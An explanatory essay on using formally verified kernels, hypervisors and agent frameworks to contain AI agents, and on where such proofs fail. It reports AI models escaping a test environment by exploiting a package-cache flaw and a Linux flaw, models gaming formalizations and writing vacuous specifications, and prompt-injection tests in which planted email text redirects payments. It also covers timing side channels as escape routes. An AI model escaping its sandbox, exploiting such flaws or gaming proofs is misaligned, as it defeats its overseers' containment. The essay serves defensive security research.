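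Linux records a process's memory twice, in a tree of regions and in the page tables, and needs complicated locking to keep the two consistent. CortenMM drops the tree and stores any extra information next to the page tables. It locks a range of addresses before changing it. In the faster of its two versions, a thread searches the page tables without a lock, then locks the lowest table that covers the whole range. Any thread that removes a table marks it stale, so if the first thread finds that the table it locked is stale, it starts again.

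Zhang and colleagues used Verus to prove that two threads can never work on overlapping ranges at once. They also proved that the four basic operations, including `map` and `unmap`, change the page table as specified and leave it a well-formed tree. The first result matters beyond Asterinas because the lock-free search uses read-copy-update, one of the Linux techniques that make proofs hard. But the proof assumes that read-copy-update itself is correct.

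These theorems do not establish isolation. In the `map` function from earlier, security depended on checking who owned the frame. CortenMM's proof shows that `map` creates the right entry for the frame it receives, but not that the frame is free of another owner. That depends on the physical page allocator, which Zhang and colleagues trust without verifying. The team also verified a separate copy of the code, because Verus could not be linked with compiler features that other parts of Asterinas use. They keep that copy consistent with the kernel's version by hand.

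| | Atmosphere | CortenMM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verified code | 6,048 lines | 1,769 lines |
| Specification and proof | 20,098 lines | 9,147 lines |
| Proof-to-code ratio | 3.3 to 1 | 5.2 to 1 |
| Verification effort | About 1.5 person-years | About 8 person-months |
| Size of the whole kernel | About 9,000 lines, including trusted Rust | 130,000 lines, without drivers |
| Properties proved | Refinement, memory safety, isolation in one arrangement | Correct locking and page-table operations |
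| Linux system calls | None | 219 of 336 |

Asterinas's compatibility has improved quickly. Asterinas (2026) announced in June that more than 100 popular packages worked on it, including Firefox and OpenAI's Codex. The announcement uses "verified" to mean that these packages were tested. The same release added two kinds of namespace and part of the cgroup system. The cgroup files for limiting processor time exist but have no effect yet.

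The release also fixed a bug in the page cache, which keeps file contents in memory. The bug had exposed uninitialised memory to user programs. The file-system code is safe Rust, so memory safety alone does not prevent this kind of leak. A finished proof of OSTD would make it much harder for a program to take over the kernel, but it would not show that the namespaces separate two containers. The namespace code lies outside OSTD, and verifying it would need the same specification that Linux lacks.

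### Narrowing the interface

A virtual machine avoids the specification problem. The guest can run ordinary Linux, and the proof has to cover only what the guest can reach. The setup link also becomes simpler, because the policy is a short list of memory, devices and network connections.

A Firecracker guest can reach the processor's virtualization features, KVM and Firecracker's own device code. Published formal work on Firecracker covers a small part of that device code. *Using Kani to Validate Security Boundaries in AWS Firecracker* (2023) describes checks on the code that limits how fast a guest may use its disk and network, and on the code that handles the queues of a guest's requests to its virtual devices. One check exposed a rounding error that let a guest slightly exceed its limit. Firecracker's developers run these checks automatically when they change the code.

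The Firecracker checks are bounded and cover individual functions, and no theorem covers Firecracker as a whole. The SeKVM proof is about a modified KVM and does not show that the host's own kernel is protected. An operator would need either a proof about the device code and the host calls it makes, or a design in which an attacker who takes over that code gains nothing.

gVisor can run in more places. Tan and colleagues chose it partly because small virtual machines need direct access to a physical server, whereas gVisor runs inside an ordinary rented virtual machine. Nobody appears to have published a formal proof about the Sentry, so the evidence for it consists of its design, tests and fuzzing.

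Proving that the Sentry behaves exactly like Linux would be a huge task, because a full specification would have to settle every small detail of every system call. In one case that Tan and colleagues traced, a program passed gVisor a record with two fields, one for the events it was waiting for and one for the answer. Linux writes only to the second field, but gVisor wrote to both, and a terminal program then used 96.6% of a processor core while doing nothing.

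A proof of isolation could ignore most of them, because returning a wrong result to the confined program does not harm the host. The proof would cover only safety, leaving compatibility to be established by testing. For gVisor, a useful theorem would be that even a compromised Sentry cannot damage the host through the calls its filter permits. That is a theorem about the host's Linux kernel, so proving it involves the difficulties of the first route.

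### Confining programs by compilation

The remaining route moves the boundary into the program's own code. In WebAssembly, a portable instruction format, a program has no instruction for a system call and no way to name an arbitrary address. It has a block of memory and refers to bytes by their position in it. In the standard 32-bit version, an access uses an index i and a fixed offset k, both below 2<sup>32</sup>, so the compiled code reads from

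base + i + k < base + 2<sup>33</sup>.

The runtime can reserve slightly more than 8 GiB above the base address and leave the unused part unmapped. Every access then either lands in the program's own memory or causes a fault, so the compiled code needs no separate check. To open a file, the program has to call a function that the runtime supplies.

Software fault isolation applies the same idea to native machine code. The compiler adds instructions that keep each memory access and jump within the program's own region, and a checker rejects any program that lacks them before it is loaded. The checker reads the final machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

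Several groups have verified parts of such systems:

- Morrisett, Tan and colleagues (2012), in *RockSalt*, proved in Coq that a checker for x86 accepts only machine code that stays within its sandbox.
- Bosamiya, Lim and Parno (2022), in *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly*, verified a compiler whose output cannot leave its sandbox.
- Johnson, Laufer and colleagues (2023), in *WaVe*, verified a runtime that handles WebAssembly programs' requests for files and network connections.

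These proofs are much smaller than a kernel proof. The confined code reaches the kernel only through the runtime, so the proofs can leave out most of Linux. They still have to assume that the kernel carries out the runtime's requests correctly and maintains its page tables.

Someone has to recompile each program for WebAssembly. That works for a short calculation, a data-processing script in an interpreter already built for WebAssembly, or a plug-in with a few defined functions. It excludes existing Linux binaries and packages that install them. Programs that generate machine code as they run, such as Java's virtual machine, need changes, and so do tools that start other processes. An agent that repairs ordinary software projects needs nearly all of these kinds of software. Tan and colleagues' coding tasks, for example, use more than a dozen languages and build systems such as Gradle, Maven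 and CMake, all of which start compilers and tests as separate programs.

### The links that remain

Every route leaves the policy to human review and assumes that the server's processor matches its model. They differ in the three links between.

| Route | Setup | Enforcement | Binary | Linux programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parts of Linux | Unproved | Unproved, apart from components such as BPF checks | Unproved, apart from some BPF compilers | All |
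| Atmosphere | Unproved | Proved for one arrangement, without timing | Unproved | None |
| Asterinas | Unproved | Page-table operations and locking only, on a copy | Unproved | More than 100 packages tested |
| Firecracker | Unproved | Parts of the device code checked; KVM proved only in modified form | Unproved | Nearly all |
| gVisor | Unproved | Unproved | Unproved | Nearly all |
| Compiled confinement | Runtime requests proved in WaVe | Proved for particular checkers and compilers | Covered where the checker reads machine code | Only recompiled ones |

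For a general coding agent, a Linux guest on a small verified core needs the fewest new proofs, since neither the guest kernel nor the programs inside it have to be verified. Developers would have to extend work like SeKVM or the Nitro Isolation Engine to the code that creates each virtual machine and emulates its devices, and then validate the binary for a server processor. Each step has a precedent on some other system, but nobody has combined them. Asterinas's developers are preparing their kernel to run as the guest in Kata Containers, where a proof of OSTD would give programs in the same virtual machine some protection from each other.

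## Where can a verified kernel still fail?

The theorems about seL4, xv6 and other kernels apply to a real machine only if the model includes everything the machine does. If the model leaves out some behaviour, an attacker may be able to exploit that behaviour without contradicting the theorem. The theorem still covers the machine if the model also allows behaviour that the machine never shows, although the verifier then has extra cases to prove.

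### A leak that the model cannot express

Suppose A and B take turns on one processor core whose cache can hold either B's data x or A's data y, but not both. Reading from the cache takes 4 clock cycles, and reading from main memory takes 200.

1. B reads x, so the cache now holds x.
2. A runs. If its secret bit is 1, it reads y, which pushes x out of the cache. If the bit is 0, it does nothing.
3. B reads x again and measures the time. If the read takes 200 cycles, the bit was 1. If it takes 4, the bit was 0.

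In an instruction-level model, the state consists of registers and memory, and a read returns the value stored at an address. B's second read returns the same value whatever A did, so both sides of the noninterference equation are equal and the proof succeeds. The two runs differ only in the contents of the cache and the duration of the read, and the model includes neither. If B reads a clock, the model can return an arbitrary number, but it cannot relate that number to A's secret.

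Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019) acknowledge in *Can We Prove Time Protection?* that seL4's verification "has no concept of time" and so supports no claim about timing channels.

One remedy would be to add exact durations to the model, but manufacturers rarely publish them. Another, described on Trustworthy Systems' project page *Time Protection*, is to try to prove that the time B observes depends only on things A cannot affect, without calculating that time.

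### Time protection in seL4

Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, built a version of seL4 that removes A's influence on B's timing in three ways.

- Partitioning: a frame's physical address determines which part of a large shared cache can hold its contents. The kernel gives A and B frames that use different parts, so neither can push out the other's data.
- Resetting: a core's smallest caches and its branch predictor, which guesses where a program will go next, cannot be divided in this way. The kernel resets them whenever it switches from one domain to another.
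- Padding: a reset takes longer if A has left more modified data to write back, so its duration could reveal what A did. If a reset can take up to 9,000 cycles, the kernel might always wait until 10,000 have passed before starting B.

The kernel's code and data also occupy the cache, so each domain gets its own copy of the kernel. A few data structures remain shared, and the kernel accesses them in a way that does not depend on earlier activity. The kernel also partitions interrupts, because a device working for A could otherwise interrupt B.

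Ge and colleagues tested the design on Arm and x86 processors. Trustworthy Systems, the group at UNSW Sydney behind much of this work, concludes that complete time protection is impossible on present hardware. The kernel can reset or partition only what the processor's design allows. Collaborators at ETH Zurich have therefore added an instruction, `fence.t`, to a RISC-V processor to support these resets, and the company PlanV plans to verify the instruction's implementation.

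The kernel proof is unfinished. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) builds on seL4's fixed timetable and existing confidentiality proof. A central task is to prove that the kernel touches only memory addresses in A's partition while A's domain runs.

*Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) reports that the researchers first changed seL4's abstract specification to record every address it touched. Operations that had previously changed nothing now changed the record, which broke many existing proofs that relied on nothing changing. More than 685 breakages remained after the team had repaired others.

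The team now relies instead on the invariant that no reference to a kernel object points outside the domain's fixed set of addresses. In September, Sison (2026) reported in *Where are we with Time Protection?* that the proof of this invariant for the abstract specification was still in progress.

The result must then extend to the C code. In a 2025 thesis, Liang explains why ordinary refinement is not enough. Even if seL4's intermediate specification, written in Haskell, accesses only permitted addresses and the C code produces the same results, the C code could still read an additional address and ignore the value. That read would change the cache.

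These proofs concern domains that do not communicate, but a sandbox has to exchange data with its harness. If the harness writes instructions into memory that an agent may read but not change, the agent's reads can push the harness's data out of the cache and slow the harness's next access. The agent can use that delay to send information back to the harness.

*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) compares several remedies. The kernel can copy data between separate buffers when it switches domains, which is slow, or reserve part of the cache for shared memory, which wastes space. Filling the cache with other data to push out the shared data still leaks. The team is now trying a RISC-V cache with partitions that the kernel can clear individually.

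### A proof about the hardware

The processor can also be designed to make a timing proof possible. Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues did this for a small RISC-V system with several cores in *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves* (2024). Their specification gives each enclave (an isolated compartment) its own computer, connected to the others only through a defined interface.

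When a core switches to another enclave, the specification replaces the old computer with a new one, keeping only the state on an explicit list, such as main memory and the contents of the program's registers. Nothing else, including caches, predictors and undiscovered channels, can carry information across. The proof must show that the real design produces the same observations as these separate computers at every clock cycle.

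In the real design, a hardware monitor rejects requests for another enclave's memory. Each core gets fixed turns to access main memory, even when it has nothing to request. Before switching enclaves, the hardware clears everything that could affect the next one.

Lau and colleagues did not have to prove that the processor computes correctly, because a processor that adds numbers wrongly can still keep enclaves apart if its mistakes do not depend on another enclave. They added a better branch predictor in about a day without changing the specification or the Coq proof. They spent three to four weeks adding caches, which meant strengthening many of the invariants about memory.

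They also describe a tempting optimisation that would be insecure. Instead of clearing the cache, the hardware could label each entry with the current value of a counter and increase the counter at every switch, so that old entries no longer count as valid. But a counter with a fixed number of bits eventually returns to zero, and entries from a much earlier enclave then become valid again. Tests might never run long enough to reach that point, whereas the proof covers executions of any length.

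The basic design has 2,410 lines, its specification 280 and its proof about 13,000. The design is a prototype, much simpler than a server processor. The proof relies on an SMT solver and an unverified translation between two hardware languages. The theorem does not cover availability or physical side channels, and it permits leaks through an enclave's running time and the time needed to clear its state. Padding could hide the clearing time, but Lau and colleagues warn that the overhead might be unacceptable.

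### Guessed instructions and disturbed memory

A kernel proof normally assumes that an instruction has no effect if the program never reaches it. In `map`, for example, the code after a failed ownership check does not run. But a real processor may predict that the check will succeed and start executing that code before the check finishes. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces can remain in the cache.

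In transient execution, a processor runs instructions and then discards their results. This breaks the assumption that discarded work leaves nothing for another program to observe, so confidentiality can fail even though the kernel's code is correct. Integrity generally survives because the processor undoes changes to registers and memory.

*VMScape* (Graf, Rüegge and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated such a leak on processors used in clouds, including AMD's Zen 5. A virtual machine could obtain data from the host program that managed its devices, because the processor's branch predictor did not fully separate guesses made for the virtual machine from those made for the host. Linux's developers then made the kernel reset the predictor before that host program runs again, which is the kind of reset that time protection requires.

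Memory disturbance breaks the more basic assumption that a memory cell keeps its value until something writes to it. The cells in modern memory chips are so small and close together that frequently accessing one row can change bits in a neighbouring row.

Suppose A's page table contains an entry for frame 6, written 0110 in binary, and B owns frame 7, written 0111. If the last bit changes, A gains access to B's frame, and both integrity and confidentiality can fail. The invariant is now false, even though no instruction wrote to the entry and every kernel function is correct.

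seL4's developers point out that traditional software testing, like formal verification, does not help with random hardware faults, such as those caused by cosmic rays. Error-correcting memory and protections inside the chips reduce the risk from hardware faults, and people have to assess them by physical testing.

### Devices that bypass the processor's page tables

With direct memory access (DMA), a network card writes each packet to an address that its driver supplies. If a faulty driver working for A supplies the address of B's frame 90, the card overwrites B's data, whatever A's page table contains.

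An IOMMU, which translates devices' addresses, prevents this if its table has no entry for frame 90. The kernel or hypervisor writes that table, so the invariant must also require each entry to point to a frame that the device's user may access.

Before the kernel reuses a frame, it must also remove the device's entry, clear any copy of the old translation inside the IOMMU, and make sure that transfers already in progress have finished. Otherwise the card could write A's packet into memory that now belongs to B. Two of the errors in Hyperkernel's specification were of this kind.

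A proof can include DMA. Kaashoek and Zeldovich modelled xv6's disk as a separate activity that can access memory between any two steps of the processor. Their driver proof temporarily lends memory to the disk, so no other code can use it during the transfer. But the theorem assumes that the disk follows the model. A disk with malicious firmware could ignore the addresses the driver supplied.

### Graphics processors

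Most agent sandboxes do not need a graphics processor (GPU), because the model runs elsewhere. An agent that trains models or writes GPU software does need one, and then much more code and hardware must work correctly.

A GPU resembles a second computer, with its own memory, address translation, scheduling and firmware, and it can access the host's memory. Its driver usually runs inside the host's kernel with full privilege and processes requests from untrusted programs. AMD's Linux driver is hundreds of times the size of seL4.

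*gpu_ext* (2025) describes a way to load small resource-management programs into the GPU and its driver. The system checks each program before running it, but its trusted computing base still includes the Linux kernel, the system's own kernel module, part of the GPU's compiler, and the GPU's driver and firmware.

Sharing one GPU between customers adds another isolation boundary. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a GPU into partitions, each with its own share of memory and cache. *PAGE404* (2026) reports a break in GPU isolation through the hardware support for page migration, which moves pages between different memories. It also cites a 2026 side-channel attack on MIG's cache partitioning. Operators should therefore not treat a partition as equivalent to a separate GPU.

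Nobody appears to have published a proof that a GPU isolates its users from one another. The phrase "GPU kernel verification" can mislead, because a GPU kernel is a program that runs on a GPU, not an operating system kernel. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (2026) and *SentryWard* (2026) concern such programs. A proof that a program multiplies matrices correctly does not show that another customer's program cannot read the matrices.

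For now, giving each sandbox a whole GPU avoids the need to isolate simultaneous users from each other on the same GPU. The host must still restrict the GPU's memory access, and the GPU must be cleared before the next customer receives it.

### Errors in the hardware model

The official RISC-V model, written in Sail, describes the processor in far more detail than most kernel proofs use, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich still found an error in it. Processors can mark a page-table entry when a program uses the page. The model had the processor read an entry, add the mark and write the entry back without checking whether it had changed in between.

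Suppose one core removes A's entry for frame 7 so that the kernel can give the frame to B. If a second core read the entry just before this and then writes the old version back with a mark, A regains access to frame 7. The researchers found the error because they could not prove their page-table invariant, and the model's developers agreed that it was a real fault.

This error was the safer kind for the proof, because the model allowed too much and the proof failed. But a processor that matched the faulty model could have broken isolation even with a correct kernel.

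The second error was in the tool that translates the Sail model into Lean. In Sail, the expression "A and B" does not evaluate B if A is false. The generated Lean code evaluated both, so B could change the processor's state even when A was false. An agent noticed this while moving the xv6 proof from Rocq to Lean. A Lean proof based on the earlier translation would have been about a processor slightly different from the one in the Sail model.

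### Testing the model

Kaashoek and Zeldovich used 77 short assembly programs to look for behaviour missing from their hardware model. The programs cover instructions, page tables, interrupts, shared memory and devices. As references, they used the QEMU emulator, a VisionFive 2 board with a physical RISC-V processor, and a circuit-level simulation of the CVA6 processor.

Each program writes its results to a 4 KB page. For every page that a reference produces, the checker has to prove in Rocq that the model can produce the same page. This is harder when several cores race to use the same memory, because different runs give different results. For each result, the proof constructs an order of steps in the model that produces it.

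The model does not define the behaviour of some operations, and a test that reaches one counts as a pass. That is reasonable in this project because the kernel theorem separately shows that xv6 never triggers these operations.

The tests exposed 35 discrepancies. The serial port model did not handle a single read spanning several of the port's one-byte registers. The interrupt controller model handled priority thresholds incorrectly. The physical board also showed the instruction-cache lag that caused xv6's program-loading bug, and the model now allows for this lag.

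The Sail model can still differ from a real processor in at least one important way. It has a cache of exactly 64 address translations, with one possible position for each. QEMU kept a translation that the model would have discarded. A kernel that fails to remove an old translation might therefore be safe in the model, if another translation happens to replace the old one, but unsafe on a real processor. Kaashoek and Zeldovich would prefer a model that allowed many cache designs, but considered that outside their project.

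The references also have faults and gaps. QEMU starts with automatic marking of page-table entries switched on, while the RISC-V standard requires a kernel to switch it on. xv6 had never done so, and its developers had missed the mistake because they tested only on QEMU. The board does not support automatic marking. The researchers also could not run their disk and serial-port tests on the board or CVA6, which have different devices. Passing all 77 tests is useful evidence about the model, but it cannot rule out a difference that none of them triggers.

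### Where testers found faults in verified software

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested how reliably a verified program works in practice. They generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers, and compared the results. If two compiled versions of a valid program gave different answers, at least one compiler was wrong. They found 325 previously unknown defects.

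One of its targets was CompCert, the compiler that researchers had proved correct. The testers found errors in CompCert's unverified front end, which processed the source code before the verified part. The model of the target processor also did not limit the size of a number stored in an instruction, so CompCert could produce invalid instructions, which the assembler rejected. After the developers fixed the reported errors, about six years of processor time spent on testing found no more wrongly compiled code. In every other compiler they tested, the testers had found errors in the middle stages, which CompCert's proof covers.

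*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that store data or coordinate work across several computers. It found 16 bugs through testing and code review. Eleven were in the code that connected the verified parts to the operating system, network or disk, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools. The study found no bugs in the verified protocols.

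Some of these bugs could crash servers or make them return wrong results. Many arose because the connecting code relied on false assumptions about its surroundings, such as how the operating system reports an error. The researchers then built a set of tests for these assumptions, and the tests could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

Both studies support the value of proof, since their methods found errors around the verified code but none in it. They also suggest directing tests at specifications, hardware models and the code that connects verified components to everything else. The sample is small, though, and the distributed systems were research prototypes.

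There can also be a gap between the proofs of two pieces of verified software. Sison points out that proofs about seL4's Microkit framework assume that each system call does what the calling program expects, but seL4's functional correctness proof covers one entry into the kernel at a time. If program A asks to receive a message and none is available, the kernel suspends A and runs program B. Several other system calls may happen before B sends the message and A continues, so A's single call spans many kernel entries. To Sison's knowledge, nobody has yet verified system calls that wait for another process.

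## Would a verified kernel contain an AI agent?

A proof about a kernel shows that the kernel enforces its policy, but not that the policy prevents harm. An agent that handles email or repairs software needs tools, access tokens and often a network connection, and even a perfect kernel will allow any harmful action the policy permits.

OpenAI (2026) reported that its models left a test environment in July 2026 through a flaw in a package cache, the one network service they were allowed to use. A verified kernel would still have let them send requests to that service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the models also exploited a flaw in a Linux machine underneath the environment, so stronger isolation there might have limited the damage.

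A policy can also fail when the software has no flaws. OpenAI disclosed that the testing company Irregular told OpenAI's models they had no internet access during an evaluation, but a configuration mistake had given them access. A proof that the kernel enforces its policy would not have caught this mistake.

Red Hat tested a virtual machine and a proxy that allowed only approved destinations, both separately and together. The virtual machine stopped an attack on the kernel but let secrets leave in an ordinary web request. The proxy blocked that request but didn't stop the kernel attack. Used together, they stopped both attacks. This was a vendor's test with one attack of each kind, but the results are what we would expect from the designs.

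### An agent that reads mail and pays bills

Suppose an agent runs in its own compartment on a verified kernel. It has a connection to its model and two capabilities. One lets it read a mailbox, and the other lets it call a payment service with a recipient, an amount and a reference text. The payment service runs in another compartment and holds the bank password.

If the kernel's integrity and confidentiality theorems apply to this configuration, they guarantee the following, whatever code the agent runs:

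- The agent cannot alter the mailbox.
- It cannot change the payment service's memory or read the bank password from it.
- It cannot use any other file or service.
- It can pass on what it reads only to its model and the payment service, apart from leaks through timing.

The kernel cannot judge whether a particular payment is right:

| The agent's request | Kernel's response | Harmful? |
| --- | --- | --- |
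| Read the bank password from the payment service's memory | Refuses | Yes |
| Pay a supplier €900 for chairs that arrived | Permits | No |
| Pay the same invoice again a week later | Permits | Yes |
| Pay €900 into an account named in a forged email | Permits | Yes |
| Pay the supplier one cent, with a private email as the reference text | Permits | Yes |

The last four requests are all valid uses of the same capability. To tell them apart, the payment service could accept only recipients on an approved list, reject repeated invoice numbers and require references in a fixed format. Those checks are ordinary code above the kernel, so they need their own specification and proof. The recipient check also depends on who can change the approved list.

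A rule about recipients and amounts cannot establish whether the chairs arrived. The service could require a matching delivery record, but someone would then have to ensure that the record is true.

### Agents in separate compartments

In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Maysara Alhindi built a team of five agents that processes invoices for a small firm. Agent frameworks typically run all their agents and tools in one process, so an attacker who hijacks one agent gains the authority of all of them. Alhindi gave each agent and each tool its own compartment.

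Each agent can call only the functions for which it holds a capability. One agent can approve payments and another can make them, so neither can pay anyone alone. With every call, seL4 passes the tool a number identifying the caller, which the caller cannot change. The bank can therefore tell which agent approved a payment, whatever that agent claims. Agents give each other work through pairs of memory regions, each writable by only one side.

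The developer fixes all of this before the system starts, so it is possible to check in advance what the whole team can do. The full list of objects and capabilities for the invoice team has 60,207 lines, so a program should do the checking.

Alhindi's program applies a rule of thumb from Meta, the Rule of Two. The rule allows an agent any two of these abilities but never all three: reading text from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and making changes or sending something out. To extend the rule to a team, the program draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can pass text to the second, either directly or through a shared tool. Let R(U) be the set of agents that untrusted text can reach along these arrows, and R(P) the set that private data can reach. The team breaks the rule if

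some agent in R(U) ∩ R(P) can change something or send something out.

Each agent in the invoice team obeyed the rule on its own, but the team broke it because text from an email could pass from the email agent to the invoice agent and on to the coordinator, which could edit the bank's list of payees. Alhindi tested this with a malicious email asking to change a supplier's account number. In 40 runs, the request reached the coordinator 23 times, and the coordinator changed the account 7 times. The attacker received no money during the test because the firm had already approved the invoices with the old account, but the next payment would have gone to the new one.

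Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a small parser that extracts only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 more runs, no part of the request reached any agent. The kernel was the same in both versions, so the improvement came from a better policy.

### What the 7% and 73% measure

Alhindi also used AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent a task, such as paying a bill, and plants an attacker's instructions in the data the agent reads. Alhindi ran 249 attack cases involving banking and workplace chat three times each. The model was OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, and seL4 ran on an emulated 64-bit Arm machine.

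Attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the agent held capabilities for every function, and 7% of the time when it held only those its task required. The list of functions given to the model was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the capabilities. Without an attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 68% to 58% with the restricted capabilities. That drop was not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

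In this first threat model, the attacker controls only text, so an attack works only if the model follows that text. In the second, the attacker can run any code in the agent's compartment. Alhindi simulated this by replacing the model with a script that made every call the attack needed. The script succeeded in 248 of the 249 cases when all functions were available. When only the restricted set was available, the kernel blocked 181 of those 248 attacks (73%).

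The other 67 attacks, or 27%, needed only functions that the task required. The 7% is lower partly because gpt-4o-mini often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions. With a more capable model, the rate could be closer to 27%. In the test with the real model, about half of the attacks that got past the restrictions used the payment function to send money to the attacker.

None of these attacks tried to break seL4. Any system that reliably blocked the same calls should do about as well, so the benchmark measures the value of limiting an agent's authority, not of verifying the kernel. A verified kernel matters when the attacker attacks the mechanism that blocks the calls.

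The prototype does not yet fully have that protection. It runs a debug build of seL4 with the MCS scheduler on an emulated machine, and the proofs do not cover that configuration. The software that sets up the compartments is also unverified. Each agent reaches its model through a relay on the host, and the emulator, not seL4, restricts network access.

Alhindi acknowledges other limits. The restricted sets of functions came from the benchmark's own solutions. This is a best case, because an operator usually has to grant access before knowing the task. The advance check requires a fixed team of agents, so it does not work for agents that create others. Most existing agent frameworks cannot run directly in these compartments. The agents' control loops are in MicroPython, a small version of Python, and the tools are small C programs.

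### A proof for every possible model output

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) applied formal proof above the kernel, to the framework that turns a model's output into actions. They used Dafny to verify the main loop of PocketFlow, a very small agent framework.

The proof treats the model as a procedure with no body, which may return any value of a type called Action. Dafny therefore has to prove each property for every action that the type allows, without assuming anything about how the model chooses. The type has four kinds of action, and the proof establishes three properties:

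- The framework reads a file only if its path is inside the workspace directory.
- It calls a tool only if the tool is on an approved list.
- It takes another step only if the agent has not reached its step limit.

The policy is a condition that every step must satisfy, covering the framework's current state, the model's action, the resulting event (such as a file read) and the next state. If an action breaks the rules, the framework produces an event with no effect. Dafny proves that an abstract specification satisfies the policy for every action, and that a more concrete model of the framework refines that specification. The policy therefore holds for action sequences of any length. Dafny also checks an executable version against the concrete model and compiles that version to Python.

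A more capable model gains nothing here, because it still has to choose from the same set of actions. But the theorem applies to the real system only if the agent cannot affect anything except through this interface, an assumption Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. Their proof does not cover the Python runtime, the sandbox, the operating system's kernel or the hardware. It also assumes that Dafny's compiler and the code that converts the model's text into an Action are correct. The theorem shows that PocketFlow requests only permitted paths, but not that the operating system opens the right file or that the agent has no other way to reach the disk.

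A verified kernel could provide much of what effect exclusivity requires, and the framework could enforce rules that a kernel cannot express. In the mailbox example, the policy Π could require every payment to go to an approved recipient and stay below a limit, because Π can refer to an action's arguments.

A broader interface weakens the guarantee. A coding agent usually needs to run arbitrary shell commands. If the approved tools include a shell, the theorem guarantees only that the agent used an approved tool, so the sandbox has to control everything the command does.

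Moon and Varshney used AI agents to write the specifications and proofs, and encountered the same problem of vacuous theorems as the xv6 project. They normally hide the framework's source code from the model while it writes the safety property, so that it cannot just describe what the code does. In one comparison they let the model see the source. The safety property referred to a field that did not fit the program, and the model never wrote to that field, so the property was true because nothing could violate it. It passed Dafny and all three automatic checks on specification quality.

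### Can people specify the properties that matter?

Some researchers have made much larger claims for proof. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably safe systems* that building AI to provably satisfy human requirements is the only path that guarantees control of artificial general intelligence. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI's environment behaves, a safety specification that defines what is acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that model.

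For a kernel, the world model is the hardware model and the safety specification is the isolation policy. Verifying an agent that pays suppliers or designs drugs might require a world model that includes human behaviour or biology.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of Hypothesis, a widely used software-testing library, objects that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. The speaker would rather spend the effort on analysing threats directly. One example is Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to make DNA synthesis machines prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Nobody knows enough biology to write that specification. The speaker also considers neural networks far too large to verify.

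The 2024 essay *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* is similarly sceptical of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. In a comment on the essay, Omohundro agreed with most of its specific points but not its conclusion. He expected AI to become much better at mathematics, and thought more powerful adversaries would make proof more necessary.

Another objection comes from computability theory. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that must decide from an agent's code whether it may run. Suppose a program simulates a machine and performs a forbidden action if the machine halts. The program is safe exactly when the machine never halts, and no procedure can confirm this for every machine that runs forever. So no set of checkable rules can admit every safe program while excluding every unsafe one. A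 time limit makes the question decidable, but a checker that is always right must run for nearly the whole limit on some programs.

This theorem does not prevent useful containment, because a gatekeeper can refuse any program it cannot verify, even a safe one. Pérez-Acle agrees, and found in simulations that the problem comes from programs built to cause it, not from typical ones. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a research centre at Cambridge, answers an earlier version of the argument by noting that engineers reason successfully about particular programs every day. An isolating kernel also avoids the prediction problem, because it can refuse a request for a forbidden file without having predicted it.

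The objection about specification is stronger, and supporters of proof have come closer to accepting it. The Safeguarded AI programme, run by Britain's research funding agency ARIA, originally aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified gatekeepers. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had dropped its plan to develop its own specialised AI because ordinary frontier models would soon have most of the necessary abilities. His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall.

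Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that by May 2026 international agreement on gatekeepers seemed less likely and the programme had made cybersecurity its initial focus. Ammann also writes that as proof becomes easier, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to examine most carefully.

Tegmark now also promotes a more limited method. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) proposes having neural networks write verified programs and deploying those programs instead of the networks. Models succeeded in writing verified programs for 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that an AI system should return a machine-checkable proof with each answer.

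Both proposals still need someone to state the right theorem. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested two models on 303 logic problems and found cases where a model changed a premise or substituted a different predicate when translating a problem into formal logic. A proof checker confirms that the conclusion follows from the translation, but not that the translation matches the original problem.

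The essay *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* takes an even more modest position, that proof should be one layer of defence among several. Proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the world. The author works on formal methods for AI security but has given up on proving that neural networks behave well, and regards human values as too vague to specify. The author thinks a superintelligent AI could probably still escape a verified sandbox through side channels, but expects such sandboxes to be useful before AI reaches that level.

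This is close to the view in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, whose speaker wants verification to be part of safety work but not to replace the rest of it. Broader research agendas take a similar view. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says formal verification could cover containment measures, but that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and expects it to secure many components without eliminating all risk.

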